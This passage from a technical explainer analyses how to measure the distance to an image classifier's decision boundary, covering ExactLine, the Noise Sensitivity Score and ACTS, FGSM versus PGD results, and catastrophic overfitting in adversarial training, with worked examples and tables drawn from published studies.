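for any finite p of at least 1. Each term grows in proportion to ηᵖ until its pixel stops, and is constant from then on. The sum is therefore made of straight pieces when plotted against ηᵖ. One sorts the pixels by when they stop, finds the piece that contains the desired size, and solves a linear equation. In the two-pixel example, an l2 size of 0.5 requires a nominal rise of 0.49 per pixel. The usual rescaling gives 0.35, which falls short of the budget once the first pixel stops. Foolbox's noise attacks originally found the scale by bisection, and newer versions use the formula.

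Along a sign direction, the l-infinity size of the clipped perturbation still equals t as long as at least one pixel can move by the full t, so FGSM distances in l-infinity remain correct even though the path bends. In l2, the distance should be the length of the displacement after clipping. Even with clipping, no later crossing is closer than the first, because no pixel moves back towards its original value as t grows, so the displacement never gets shorter.

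Chen and Gu treat clipping as part of the classifier, which lets the search follow a straight line, but the distance along that line has the same l2 error. With clipping, every pixel along a sign direction has reached 0 or 1 by t = 1, so if the prediction has not changed by then, there is no boundary to find in that direction.

### Computing every crossing exactly

For many networks, every crossing on a line can be found without choosing a step size. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, introduced the ExactLine algorithm for piecewise linear networks, meaning those whose input space divides into regions on each of which the network is a linear function plus a constant. ExactLine works one layer at a time to cut a segment from a point Q to a point R into pieces on which the network's output changes at a constant rate.

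Fully connected layers, convolutions and batch normalisation (with its parameters fixed after training) are affine, meaning linear plus a constant. An affine layer turns a straight segment into another straight segment, so it adds no cuts.

A ReLU layer replaces each negative value by zero. Along a straight segment, value i moves steadily from Qᵢ to Rᵢ and changes sign at most once, at the fraction

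α = −Qᵢ / (Rᵢ − Qᵢ)

of the way along. ExactLine computes this fraction for every unit, keeps those between 0 and 1, and sorts them. Between two neighbouring cuts no unit changes sign, so on that piece the layer acts as an affine function.

Max-pooling layers output the largest value in each of many small windows. At these layers, ExactLine follows the segment and splits it wherever a different value in a window becomes the largest.

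The output of a ReLU or max-pooling layer is a path made of straight pieces, and ExactLine treats each piece as a new segment for the next layer. The new cuts are easy to map back to the original line because affine functions preserve ratios. A cut 40% of the way along a piece inside the network is also 40% of the way along the corresponding piece of the input line.

After the last layer, every class score and every gap changes linearly along each piece. If a gap falls from a at the start of a piece to −b at its end, with a and b positive, it reaches zero at a fraction a/(a + b) of the way along the piece. The boundary distance is the distance to the earliest such zero over all pieces and rival classes.

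Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the cuts with a tiny network that takes a person's age and income in thousands of dollars. It computes

z₁ = −1.7 × age + income + 3
z₂ = 2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3

and applies a ReLU to both. They follow someone from age 20 with an income of 30 to age 30 with an income of 50. In their example the outputs are a loan-approval score and a premium, but we can also read them as the scores of two classes.

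| Fraction of the way | Input | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | Gap, class 2 minus class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (20, 30) | (−1, 4) | (0, 4) | 4 |
| 1/3 | (23.3, 36.7) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| 2/3 | (26.7, 43.3) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 |
| 1 | (30, 50) | (2, −2) | (2, 0) | −2 |

The affine layer does not cut the line. In the ReLU layer, the first unit changes sign at 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3 and the second at 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3, so the line has three pieces. The gap goes from 2 to −1 on the middle piece, so it reaches zero two-thirds of the way along that piece, or 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9 of the way along the whole line. Both scores are 2/3 there, and the prediction changes from class 2 to class 1. The boundary distance is 12.4 in l2 and 11.1 in l-infinity, in mixed units of years and thousands of dollars.

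Extending the first piece in a straight line would put the crossing at 2/3. This estimate is too large because the first score starts to rise at 1/3, after which the gap closes 1.5 times as fast. Bisection would get within a thousandth of 5/9 in ten tests. Unlike bisection, ExactLine also shows that the prediction doesn't change any earlier.

This method also works on a clipped path. Clipping z to the range 0 to 1 is the same as computing ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), so one can add clipping as an extra layer in front of the network. The cuts then include the points where pixels stop changing.

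The time and memory needed depend on the number of pieces. With l ReLU layers of d units each, this number can grow in proportion to dˡ, but real counts are much lower because most units never change sign along a given line. On lines from a black image to CIFAR-10 test images, Sotoudeh and Thakur found averages from about 2,600 pieces for one network to about 14,000 for another. ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. On large ImageNet networks it took over an hour, mostly because of max-pooling layers. Storing the internal values for every cut on these networks could require hundreds of gigabytes, so the program had to divide the line into parts. These runs used only CPUs, and graphics processors might be much faster.

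ExactLine misses nothing on its line, apart from rounding errors in where the cuts fall. But it doesn't apply to networks with smoothly curved functions such as tanh, or to standard vision Transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear. These networks require scanning the line instead. Sotoudeh and Thakur also used ExactLine to test Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that networks behave almost linearly around an image.

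### Errors that stop further out

The two-class example has a single crossing, so any of the methods would work, but real networks can have several crossings along a line. Sotoudeh and Thakur examined a network that advises an aircraft how to turn when another approaches. On one line of head-on encounters, ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" advice within a range of "weak left". A plot made by sampling the same line missed it.

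Image classifiers show the effect in ordinary attack results. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, attacked four pre-trained networks on 2,000 images from the ImageNet validation set. These are the percentages of FGSM attacks that succeeded:

| Network | l-infinity, 4/255 | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 1.0 | l2, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
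| VGG-16 | 97.7 | 96.2 | 95.0 | 97.3 |
| WideResNet-101 | 87.1 | 83.8 | 73.2 | 82.2 |
| ViT-B | 64.5 | 70.1 | 40.4 | 46.1 |

Doubling the l-infinity budget from 4/255 to 8/255 made FGSM less successful on three of the four networks. FGSM's direction doesn't depend on the budget, so if every error persisted, a larger budget could only add errors. At least 2.0% of the attacked images on ResNet-50, 1.5% on VGG-16 and 3.3% on WideResNet-101 must therefore have been misclassified at 4/255 but classified correctly again at 8/255. The true shares are probably higher, because images misclassified only at 8/255 offset some of the errors that disappeared. For the same reason, FGSM's higher success rate on ViT-B at 8/255 doesn't show that errors on that network persist.

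The l2 results rise throughout, and so do Rossolini's FGSM results on CIFAR-10. Distance may be the main reason. On a 224 × 224 colour image, changing every value by 4/255 gives an l2 length of about 6, and 8/255 gives about 12, so the l2 tests stop much closer to the original image. But they also follow a different direction, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The error under the best possible attack can't fall as the budget grows, so a drop in FGSM's success doesn't mean the network has become more robust. FGSM's success can fall because FGSM always takes the full step and may overshoot. PGD can stop anywhere within the budget, and with 20 steps it succeeded on at least 99.7% of images at both l-infinity budgets on all four networks. An evaluator who wants to keep FGSM's direction can avoid overshooting by trying shorter steps first, as Foolbox does.

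Much closer to the image, reversals are very rare. Wang and colleagues call an image an "attack flip" if an attack on it succeeds at one noise level but fails at a higher one. They counted flips on the ImageNet validation set for Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, at noise levels of 0.1/255, 0.2/255 and 0.3/255. For FGSM, each of the nine comparisons (three networks and three pairs of levels) had at most one flip. On ResNet-50, the error rates imply that the smallest noise caused errors on about 9,300 images that the network had classified correctly, and only one of them was classified correctly again at the largest. These counts are minimums, because testing three noise levels can't reveal errors that begin and end between two of them. Still, Rossolini's smaller budget is 13 times Wang and colleagues' largest, which probably explains most of the contrast.

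Wang and colleagues found more flips with BIM and PGD, up to 10 and 8 images respectively in a comparison. These flips have a different meaning, because a changing-direction attack follows a different path at each budget, so its results at two budgets don't lie on one line. Wang and colleagues also suggest that flips cast doubt on lower bounds as a measure of robustness, but that doesn't seem to follow. A lower bound on the minimum adversarial distance guarantees that there are no errors within some radius, and a correct classification beyond the first error doesn't contradict it.

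For ordinarily trained networks and budgets well below one grey level, bisection from the edge of the budget will nearly always find the first crossing. Scanning the line first is worthwhile at budgets of 4/255 or 8/255, and for networks trained on one-step adversarial examples. Such networks can develop boundary distortion, where a full-length step fails but a shorter one along the same line succeeds.

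## Estimating that distance from the gradient: the Noise Sensitivity Score and its successor

Bisection and scanning take ten or more forward passes per input, and ExactLine can take over an hour on a large network. In 2018 Agarwal and colleagues proposed the Noise Sensitivity Score (NSS), which estimates the boundary distance from measurements at a single point. It divides the gap by the rate at which it is closing, much as one estimates travel time from distance and speed.

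### Gap divided by closing speed

Let v be a direction of unit length, and write the gap between the predicted class p and a rival class j as

Gⱼ(x) = f_p(x) − fⱼ(x).

To find out how fast the gaps shrink along v, one needs the slopes of the scores. The Jacobian of a classifier at x is the table of all these slopes, with one row per class and one column per input number, so that row j is the gradient of score j. For a small displacement δ,

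f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + D(x) δ,

where D(x) is the Jacobian. This is the straight-line approximation behind FGSM, applied to every score at once and not just to the loss. Multiplying D(x) by v gives one number uⱼ per class, the rate at which that class's score rises per unit of distance. The closing speed for rival j is

rⱼ = uⱼ − u_p,

the rival's rise plus the predicted class's fall. After a distance t the gap is roughly Gⱼ − t rⱼ, which reaches zero at t = Gⱼ / rⱼ. The prediction changes as soon as any gap reaches zero, so the estimate is the smallest of these ratios:

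NSS = minimum over rivals j of Gⱼ / rⱼ

A widening gap has a negative closing speed, so its ratio would be a negative distance. Agarwal and colleagues replace any such ratio with a large cap, C, which they set to 100. An input on which every gap widens therefore gets a score of 100.

They write all this in terms of losses, where the predicted class has the lowest value. If yⱼ is the loss for class j and sⱼ its rate of change along v, the ratio becomes

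(yⱼ − y_p) / (s_p − sⱼ).

The difference s_p − sⱼ is positive when the gap is closing, because a successful attack raises the predicted class's loss and lowers a rival's. Losses give the same result as scores because the cross-entropy loss for class j is minus its score plus a term that is identical for all classes, and that term cancels in both the numerator and the denominator.

It would not cancel if one used probabilities. Suppose a two-class classifier has a score gap of m that closes at a constant rate r. The true distance is m/r, but the ratio from the two probabilities is sinh(m)/r, because the probabilities flatten out as the classifier becomes confident. With a gap of 5, the estimate is about 15 times too large. The boundary is in the same place either way, so the error comes entirely from applying a straight-line approximation to a curve created by an unnecessary conversion to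 probabilities.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the score as a time, but they measure speed per unit of l2 length, so NSS is an l2 distance in the input space. An FGSM step of size ε on d input values has l2 length ε√d, so dividing NSS by √d converts it to an FGSM budget. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is 388, and with a score of 0.5, FGSM should succeed once ε reaches about 0.0013, a third of a grey level. Preprocessing can change the unit, though. PyTorch's ImageNet networks expect pixel values divided by a standard deviation of about 0.23, and taking gradients after that division makes the distances about 4.4 times as large.

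NSS uses only the product of the Jacobian with v. Computing the full Jacobian of an ImageNet classifier, which has about 150 million entries, would take 1,000 backward passes, one per class. The product with v is the derivative of the scores with respect to the single number t, so forward-mode differentiation computes it in one pass. Two forward passes also give a good approximation, (f(x + hv) − f(x)) / h for a small h. Most of the remaining computation is the backward pass that finds v.

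### The nearest rival is not always the runner-up

Suppose a classifier gives an image scores of 3.0 for cat, 1.8 for dog and 1.2 for bird. Along some direction, the cat score falls by 3 per unit of distance, while the dog score rises by 1 and the bird score by 6. The cat–dog gap is 1.2 and shrinks by 4 per unit of distance, so it reaches zero at a distance of 0.30. The cat–bird gap is larger, at 1.8, but it shrinks by 9 per unit and reaches zero sooner, at 0.20, so the NSS is 0.20.

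| Distance moved | Cat | Dog | Bird | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | cat |
| 0.20 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | tie of cat and bird |
| 0.30 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.0 | bird |

Dog has the second-highest score at the start, but bird is the first class to overtake cat. To save computation, an earlier metric by Osbert Bastani and colleagues assumed that an adversarial example would belong to the second most probable class, and Agarwal and colleagues criticise it for this. On this image, that assumption would make the estimated distance 50% larger.

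Keeping only the target class's ratio adapts the score to targeted attacks. If the class scores change linearly, this ratio is a lower bound on the targeted distance, because the target may reach the predicted class's score while a third class scores higher. For example, if the target is "dog", its score reaches that of the predicted class, "cat", at a distance of 0.30, but the classifier outputs "bird" there.

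The derivation does not require v to be a gradient direction. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the score also works for random noise, once the noise is drawn and its direction fixed.

### Histograms of inputs that fall

To validate NSS, Agarwal and colleagues used the same thirteen pairings of network and dataset as in their error-rate comparison. They applied the smallest noise level to each image and, if the network still classified it correctly, computed the score at the resulting point. They then raised the noise to three higher levels, noted which images the network misclassified at each, and drew histograms of the scores with the misclassified images in different colours.

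On every network, with both FGSM and FGM, the misclassified images had the lowest scores, and the coloured region spread to the right as the noise grew. If the score ordered the images perfectly, a vertical line would separate the misclassified images from the rest. Agarwal and colleagues found nearly vertical boundaries in all the charts except those for the two plain MNIST networks, MLP1 and MLP2. The boundary was generally less steep at the largest noise, which they attribute to the straight-line approximation becoming less accurate with distance.

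A vertical boundary shows that the scores rank the images correctly, but not that they equal the true distances. For FGSM, one can predict where the boundary should be. Raising the noise from 0.3/256 to 0.75/256 on a 224 × 224 image increases the l2 length of the noise by 0.68. If the scores were exact and pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the images that became misclassified would be those with scores below 0.68. A boundary at 1.4 would also be vertical, but every score would be twice the true distance.

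The initial noise also removes the most fragile images from scoring. Under FGSM, it made VGG-19 misclassify about 72% of the ImageNet images the network had originally classified correctly. For Inception-v3, the most resistant of the four ImageNet networks, it was 45%. Agarwal and colleagues write that the starting noise can take any value, including zero, without affecting the metric. That would hold if the scores changed linearly, because starting further along the line would then shorten each distance by a known amount. If the scores change nonlinearly, the gap between them and the rate at which it closes both depend on where they are measured.

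If FGM multiplied the raw gradient g by ε, an image would be misclassified once ε reached its NSS divided by ‖g‖₂. Two images with the same score but very different gradient lengths would then be misclassified at very different noise levels, and the boundary in the FGM chart would be ragged. The boundaries were mostly near vertical, so Agarwal and colleagues probably did rescale the gradient, despite the formula they give.

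### The Adversarial Converging Time Score

Bo Dong, who co-wrote the NSS paper, is also an author of its successor. Wang and colleagues named the new metric the Adversarial Converging Time Score (ACTS). For a one-step attack such as FGSM, it is the same minimum ratio with the same kind of cap, calculated at the original image with no initial noise. (Their formula has "argmin", which would return the class with the smallest ratio, but they clearly mean the ratio itself.)

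What is new is the treatment of changing-direction attacks. If an attack takes N steps δ₁ to δ_N, ACTS estimates the rate of change of score j as the average

uⱼ ≈ (1/N) Σ ∇fⱼ(x) · δ_q / ‖δ_q‖₂,

where the sum runs over the steps q. Every term uses the gradient at the original image x. That gradient can come out of the sum, which leaves

uⱼ ≈ ∇fⱼ(x) · w,

where w is the average of the unit-length step directions. ACTS for a multi-step attack is therefore a linear estimate along a single direction after all, namely the attack's average direction. The attack's steps do respond to the local curvature, but in ACTS this affects only which steps go into the average, not the slopes that one multiplies them by. Wang and colleagues do say that the average speed has limited accuracy.

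The average w is also shorter than one unit whenever the steps point in different directions. If an attack takes two equal steps at right angles, w has a length of 0.71. A score of 1 means the attack would travel a path of length 1 and end up 0.71 from the original image. The multi-step score isn't directly comparable to the one-step score because it estimates the length of a path rather than a distance.

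To save time, Wang and colleagues calculate the ratio only for the ten most probable rival classes. This could miss a less probable class whose high closing speed might make it the first to overtake, as the cat, dog and bird example shows. The omission seems to matter very little in practice, since extending the list to 20 or 50 classes never changed their measure of the score's errors by more than 0.4 percentage points, and sometimes made it slightly worse. With ten classes, ACTS took 0.04 to 0.05 seconds per ImageNet image for a one-step attack, and 0.09 to 0.13 seconds for a multi-step attack, on one Tesla V100 graphics card.

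Their first test used a problem with a known answer. They trained a two-layer network to imitate an AND gate, which takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs "1" only if both are at least 0.5. The network was right on 99.7% of test inputs. Among inputs with the answer "1", FGSM scores were low near the boundary and tended to rise further away, with the highest score at (1, 1), as it should be. A stricter test could have checked the values of the scores as well as their pattern, because if FGSM lowers both inputs equally, the distance to the boundary along its line is √2 times the amount by which the smaller input exceeds 0.5.

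### How much the two groups overlap

The main test of ACTS improves on the NSS histograms by adding a numerical measure of overlap. Wang and colleagues scored and then attacked every ImageNet validation image that a network classified correctly. They drew one histogram of the scores for images on which the attack succeeded and another for those on which it failed, then divided the area where the two overlap by the total area. This is the error rate one would get by guessing that every image in a bar had the same outcome as most images in that bar.

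Whether an overlap is low enough to be good depends on the sizes of the two groups. If 20% of images fall, a score unrelated to robustness gets an overlap of about 20%, because always guessing "survives" is wrong for one image in five. The table gives the measured overlap and, in brackets, the overlap of an unrelated score, calculated from the accuracies that Wang and colleagues report. All figures are percentages. The column headings are l-infinity noise levels.

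| Attack | Network | 0.1/255 | 0.2/255 | 0.3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Inception-v3 | 1.46 (21) | 3.54 (35) | 4.71 (44) |
| FGSM | ResNet-50 | 2.95 (25) | 6.42 (42) | 9.14 (46) |
| FGSM | VGG-16 | 2.14 (27) | 4.29 (47) | 5.71 (39) |
| PGD | Inception-v3 | 1.33 (22) | 3.26 (41) | 4.85 (47) |
| PGD | ResNet-50 | 1.72 (26) | 4.70 (49) | 6.62 (35) |
| PGD | VGG-16 | 1.87 (28) | 3.73 (48) | 4.89 (31) |

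The table leaves out BIM, whose results raise separate doubts. For the other two attacks, ACTS makes 6% to 20% as many errors as an uninformative score would, which is a strong result for a calculation at a single point.

Wang and colleagues attribute the growth in overlap at higher noise levels to the weakening of the linear approximation. Part of the growth comes instead from changes in group sizes. As the noise rises from 0.1/255 to 0.3/255, the FGSM groups for Inception-v3 become more equal in size, which alone would roughly double the overlap. But the measured overlap more than triples, and in all six rows it also grows relative to the useless score at each step. The approximation therefore does seem to get worse with distance, though less sharply than one would infer from the raw figures.

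They also attribute the very low scores among the survivors to attack flips. But under FGSM, flips are far too rare to explain much of the overlap, which is about 1,800 images on Inception-v3 at the largest noise level.

Their comparison between networks is more speculative. They guess that ResNet-50's scores curve more around the test images than those of Inception-v3 and VGG-16, because its FGSM overlaps are the highest of the three. Under PGD, though, ResNet-50 has a slightly lower overlap than VGG-16 at the smallest noise level, so the difference may depend on the attack as much as on the network.

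### A widening gap can still close

Both papers state that an attack cannot succeed if the closing speed is negative. They list three ways the speed can be negative: the predicted class's score rises while the rival's falls, both rise but the predicted class's rises faster, or both fall but the rival's falls faster. In all three cases, the gap between the scores is widening at the point of measurement. To first order, the gap never closes, but in a real network it can still close further along the line.

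Suppose a gap of 1.0 widens at a speed of 0.5 up to a distance of 0.2, where a ReLU unit switches on and the gap starts to close at a speed of 4. The gap peaks at 1.1 and reaches zero at a distance of 0.475. If the other rivals' gaps also widen, the score is 100, even though the input is misclassified before 0.5. The score can also predict an error where there is none, because a gap that is closing at the start may stop closing before it reaches zero.

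For FGSM and FGM, the cap should hardly ever apply at the original image. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is minus the sum of the gap gradients, each weighted by its rival's probability pⱼ, and so

∇J · v = Σ pⱼ rⱼ,

where ∇J is the loss gradient and the sum runs over all rivals. Both attacks choose v so that the left side is positive, unless the gradient is zero. At least one closing speed on the right must then be positive too. This means that when an attack follows the loss gradient, a score of 100 at the original image suggests a technical problem, such as a gradient that rounding has reduced to zero, or a promising rival outside the top ten.

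The guarantee fails for random directions, which may well widen every gap at first. It also fails for NSS as Agarwal and colleagues tested it, because they chose v at the original image but measured the speeds after adding the initial noise. If the network curves enough between those two points, v may no longer raise the loss at the second. The cap would then mark inputs on which the attack is becoming less effective, though a search further along the line might still find an error.

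### How straight the scores really are

In the loan example, the linear estimate from the start of the line is 2/3 and the true crossing is at 5/9. The size of this error follows a simple rule. When a gap reaches zero, the average closing speed up to that point, multiplied by the distance, must equal the initial gap. Therefore

estimated distance / true distance = average speed up to the crossing / speed at the start.

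The loan applicant's gap of 4 closes at a speed of 6 at first and at an average speed of 7.2 up to the crossing, so the estimate is 7.2/6 = 1.2 times the true distance. NSS overestimates the distance when the closing speed increases along the way and underestimates it when the speed decreases.

Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine to measure how far image classifiers depart from linearity. If a network were linear between an image and its FGSM version, the line between them would be a single piece, but they found many pieces. FGSM lines also usually had more pieces per unit of distance than random lines of the same length from the same images. For ordinarily trained networks, the median ratio was 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10, where the middle half of the ratios lay between 1.60 and 2.02. An evaluator who follows the gradient therefore tends to move in a direction where the network is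 less linear than in a random one, which makes a linear estimate less reliable.

A line with a thousand tiny bends can still be almost straight, so the number of pieces alone doesn't show how far the network is from linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur note this, so they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradient on each piece of the FGSM line, weighting the pieces by length. The average error was more than 250%. They conclude that the tangent plane at the image approximates the network poorly over these distances, and that their results falsify the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples.

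Even with a gradient error of 250%, the closing speed that NSS uses can be fairly accurate, because it depends only on the component of each gap's gradient along v. Suppose a gap's gradient changes by a vector 2.5 times its own length. If that vector is at right angles to v, the closing speed stays the same. A change in a random direction would be nearly at right angles, since a random vector in d dimensions typically has only about 1/√d of its length along any given direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, such a change would alter the closing speed along a typical FGSM direction by about 6%. Real changes in the gradient are surely not random, so this figure is closer to a best case than a forecast.

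The distances probably differ as well. One example illustrated by Sotoudeh and Thakur uses an FGSM perturbation of 3%. If that is a share of the pixel range, it is about ten times the largest noise that Agarwal and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Most of the bends on the longer line would then lie beyond the distances at which anyone has tested NSS.

Along FGSM lines, ordinarily trained networks had a median of 3.05 times as many pieces on MNIST, and 3.37 times as many on CIFAR-10, as networks trained with DiffAI, a robust training method that uses provable bounds on a network's errors. Compared with networks trained on PGD examples, the ordinary networks had 1.48 times as many pieces on CIFAR-10 but only 0.88 times as many on MNIST. A robust network's boundary is also further away, so the NSS estimate has to hold over a longer distance, which could offset any accuracy gained from having fewer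 pieces.

*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) uses the same linear step but makes a stronger claim. It studies classifiers that first predict human-readable concepts and then use them to choose a class. For each input, it finds the smallest l2 change to the concepts that would make each rival class win, and takes the minimum over the rivals. If the final stage is linear, the change needed for one rival is its gap divided by the l2 length of the gap's gradient. This is the NSS ratio, except that each rival has its own best direction instead of one shared v. The paper reports the reciprocal, which it calls attackability, so that fragile inputs get high values. Averaging reciprocals gives the most weight to the smallest distances. The midpoint and edge classifiers for night and day photographs have the same average distance, but their average attackability would be 0.36 and 2.0,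 respectively.

For nonlinear final stages, *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* applies the same formula to a local linear approximation and describes the result as a conservative lower bound on the true minimal change. The result is not always a lower bound. If the gap shrinks faster as the input approaches the boundary, as in the loan example, the true change is smaller than the linear estimate.

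### Averaging the speed over several steps

Agarwal and colleagues say NSS may be inaccurate for large noise levels, and suggest a multi-step version. It divides the noise level into several small steps, measures the closing speed at each stage along the line, and uses the average. The Jacobian changes between stages while the direction stays fixed, which is the reverse of multi-step ACTS. Agarwal and colleagues expect this version to be rarely necessary, because noise that people can't see is too small to need it.

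It is less of a remedy than it appears. With many small stages up to a distance T, the average closing speed is the total amount by which the gap has shrunk, divided by T. No gradients are needed to find this, since two forward passes give the gap at the start and at T. The estimated distance is then

T × G(0) / (G(0) − G(T)),

which is the point where a straight line through those two gaps reaches zero. It is exact if T happens to be the crossing, but it can be poor if T is too far out. On the loan line, the closing speed is 6 on the first third, 9 on the second and 3 on the last. The average over the whole line is 6, so the estimate is 2/3, exactly as wrong as before. Stopping halfway gives an average of 7 and an estimate of 0.571, close to the true 0.556. To choose a good T one already has to know roughly where the boundary is.

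Using the estimate as a first guess for a search seems more useful. The search starts by checking the classifier's prediction at the estimated distance. If the prediction has changed, the search bisects between that point and the original image. If it hasn't, the search moves further out until it does, and then bisects. A good estimate removes the need for most of the forward passes, and even a bad one adds only a few. The search returns a distance at which the prediction does change, although it can miss a range of errors closer to the original image.

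### Why the ranking survives

Although the errors in individual distances may be large, the histograms separate the images whose predicted label changes from the rest quite well. One reason is that errors shared by all inputs don't affect their ranking. If the average speed on the way to the boundary were half the initial speed for every image, every score would be half the true distance and the ranking would still be correct. Only differences in this ratio between images can cause ranking errors.

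Even these differences matter only when they are large compared with the differences between the distances themselves. An error of 30% can reverse the order of two images whose distances are 0.20 and 0.22, but not of two whose distances are 0.02 and 0.2. The overlap measure is even less sensitive to such errors, because it depends only on which side of a noise level each image falls. An image whose true distance is ten times the noise level counts as a success even if its score is wrong by a factor of five. Low overlaps therefore suggest that most images either lie well away from the noise level or have reasonably accurate scores, but they don't show which.

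The tests are also easier than they look because the score and the attack share a direction. Wang and colleagues calculate the FGSM score along the FGSM line and then check it with FGSM, so the only possible source of error is the straight-line approximation over a fraction of a grey level. If FGSM picks a bad direction for an image, the score will be high, the attack will fail, and the result will count as a correct prediction in the histogram, even if a small perturbation in another direction would cause a misclassification. A low overlap is therefore good evidence that ACTS predicts the outcome of a given attack, but it doesn't show how well ACTS estimates the minimum adversarial distance.

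The score depends even more closely on the attack for PGD, because calculating the average speed requires the attack's own steps. By then, PGD has already been run at some budget, and its success or failure there is known. The score can only add information about other budgets, where PGD would take a different path. For FGSM, a single forward pass at x + εv also shows whether the attack succeeds at a given ε, without any estimate. The one-step score adds an estimated distance for each input along its own attack line, so the inputs can be ranked without a separate test at every budget.

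## When one direction per input gives false assurance

Measuring along one direction can overestimate the minimum adversarial distance but never underestimate it, so a short boundary distance proves fragility, while a long one is only weak evidence of robustness.

### A boundary that curves around the input

Suppose a two-class classifier takes two numbers, a and b, and its gap is

G = 1 − a − 4b².

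At the input (0, 0), the gap is 1 and its slope is −1 in a and 0 in b, so the gradient attack moves along a. The gap shrinks at a constant rate of 1 and reaches zero at a distance of 1. NSS also gives 1, the exact distance along this line. But the boundary is a parabola that bends back around the input on both sides, and its nearest point, (0.125, 0.468), is less than half as far away.

PGD can follow the bend. Let it start at (0, 0.05), with l2 steps of 0.1 and a budget of 0.6. The gradient there leans slightly towards b, and it leans further as b grows. After six steps PGD reaches an error at (0.35, 0.49). Going back to the input and measuring along the straight line to that point gives a distance close to the minimum:

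| Direction from the input | Boundary distance (l2) |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | 1.000 |
| Towards the point where PGD ends | 0.515 |
| Towards the nearest error | 0.484 |

The small initial offset is essential because the slope in b is exactly zero at (0, 0). PGD started there would take every step along a and find no adversarial example within the budget. A random start avoids this problem.

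### One step against many

On real networks, a multi-step attack can succeed far more often than a one-step attack. With an l-infinity budget of 4/255, Rossolini found that one-step FGSM succeeded on 64.5% of images for ViT-B and 20-step PGD on 99.7%. For ResNet-50 the figures were 92.9% and 100%. PGD must have broken about 99% of the ViT-B images that survived FGSM, so surviving FGSM was almost no evidence that an image was safe at this budget. FGSM also makes ViT-B look 28 points more robust than ResNet-50, but the gap under PGD is only 0.3 points.

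Rossolini restricts one comparison of attacks to correctly classified images but doesn't say whether the same restriction applies to these figures. If the figures include images the networks already misclassified, those images count as successes for both attacks, and the gap among the remaining images is even wider. Some of the gap comes from overshooting rather than a poor direction.

At much smaller budgets FGSM misses far less. Wang and colleagues ran a three-step PGD attack as well as FGSM on the ImageNet validation set. Their accuracies give the minimum share of FGSM's survivors that PGD broke:

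| Network | 0.1/255 | 0.2/255 | 0.3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 15.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.3% | 10.9% | 23.6% |
| VGG-16 | 1.1% | 8.6% | 19.6% |

PGD with three steps is a fairly weak attack, so the true shares could be higher. The trend still fits a gradient that hardly changes direction within a tenth of a grey level but changes considerably over several grey levels. For a per-input score such as NSS or ACTS, low scores are therefore more trustworthy than high ones. An input with a high score is far from the boundary along the chosen direction, so a different direction is more likely to reach the boundary sooner.

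### A BIM result that looks like FGSM

Wang and colleagues also ran BIM with three steps, each half the budget, as they did for PGD. BIM was stronger than PGD in eight of nine comparisons, which is odd because the two attacks should differ mainly in where they start. Odder still, accuracy under BIM at 0.2/255 equals accuracy under FGSM at 0.3/255 to two decimals on all three networks.

This would happen if BIM took its three steps in one unchanged direction and nothing pulled it back inside the budget. It would then travel 1.5 times the budget, and 1.5 × 0.2/255 is 0.3/255. If so, the other BIM results should fall on the FGSM curve as well, at 0.15/255 and 0.45/255. The table arranges the accuracies (in percent) on that assumption:

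| Distance travelled, in units of 1/255 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | FGSM | BIM | FGSM | FGSM and BIM | BIM |
| Inception-v3 | 61.16 | 55.10 | 50.03 | 43.05 | 36.68 |
| ResNet-50 | 57.45 | 50.08 | 43.94 | 34.77 | 25.47 |
| VGG-16 | 52.35 | 44.38 | 37.73 | 27.71 | 18.46 |

Each row falls smoothly and gradually levels off, as a single curve would. The ACTS overlaps for the two matching settings also differ by at most 0.01 points.

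This is an inference from the published numbers, and one result doesn't fit it. On a sample of 1,000 images, Wang and colleagues also computed overlaps for CLEVER, a per-input score that doesn't depend on the attack. If BIM and FGSM had succeeded on the same images, CLEVER's overlaps would also have to match, but its l2 version on Inception-v3 has overlaps of 12.16% under BIM and 17.80% under FGSM. Perhaps that comparison used a different run of the attack. In any case, the BIM results are poor evidence about what changing direction adds, so the comparison above uses PGD. If the explanation is right, the BIM "attack flips" that Wang and colleagues counted are also reversals along a fixed line.

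### Training that defeats only the one-step attack

The networks discussed so far had ordinary training, and FGSM missed errors because the decision boundary curved. Training can also make FGSM fail without removing the errors.

Adversarial training attacks the network on each batch of images, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. PGD with N steps requires N gradient computations per batch for the attack alone, and FGSM requires one, so FGSM is a tempting substitute. But the loss on FGSM images can fall either because the network becomes robust around its training images or because it changes so that the FGSM step no longer leads to an error. The second outcome is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless for finding nearby errors that still exist.

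Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, gave the name catastrophic overfitting to a sudden version of this, in which accuracy under PGD drops to zero during training. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 for a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD and ten random restarts:

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image itself, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
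| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

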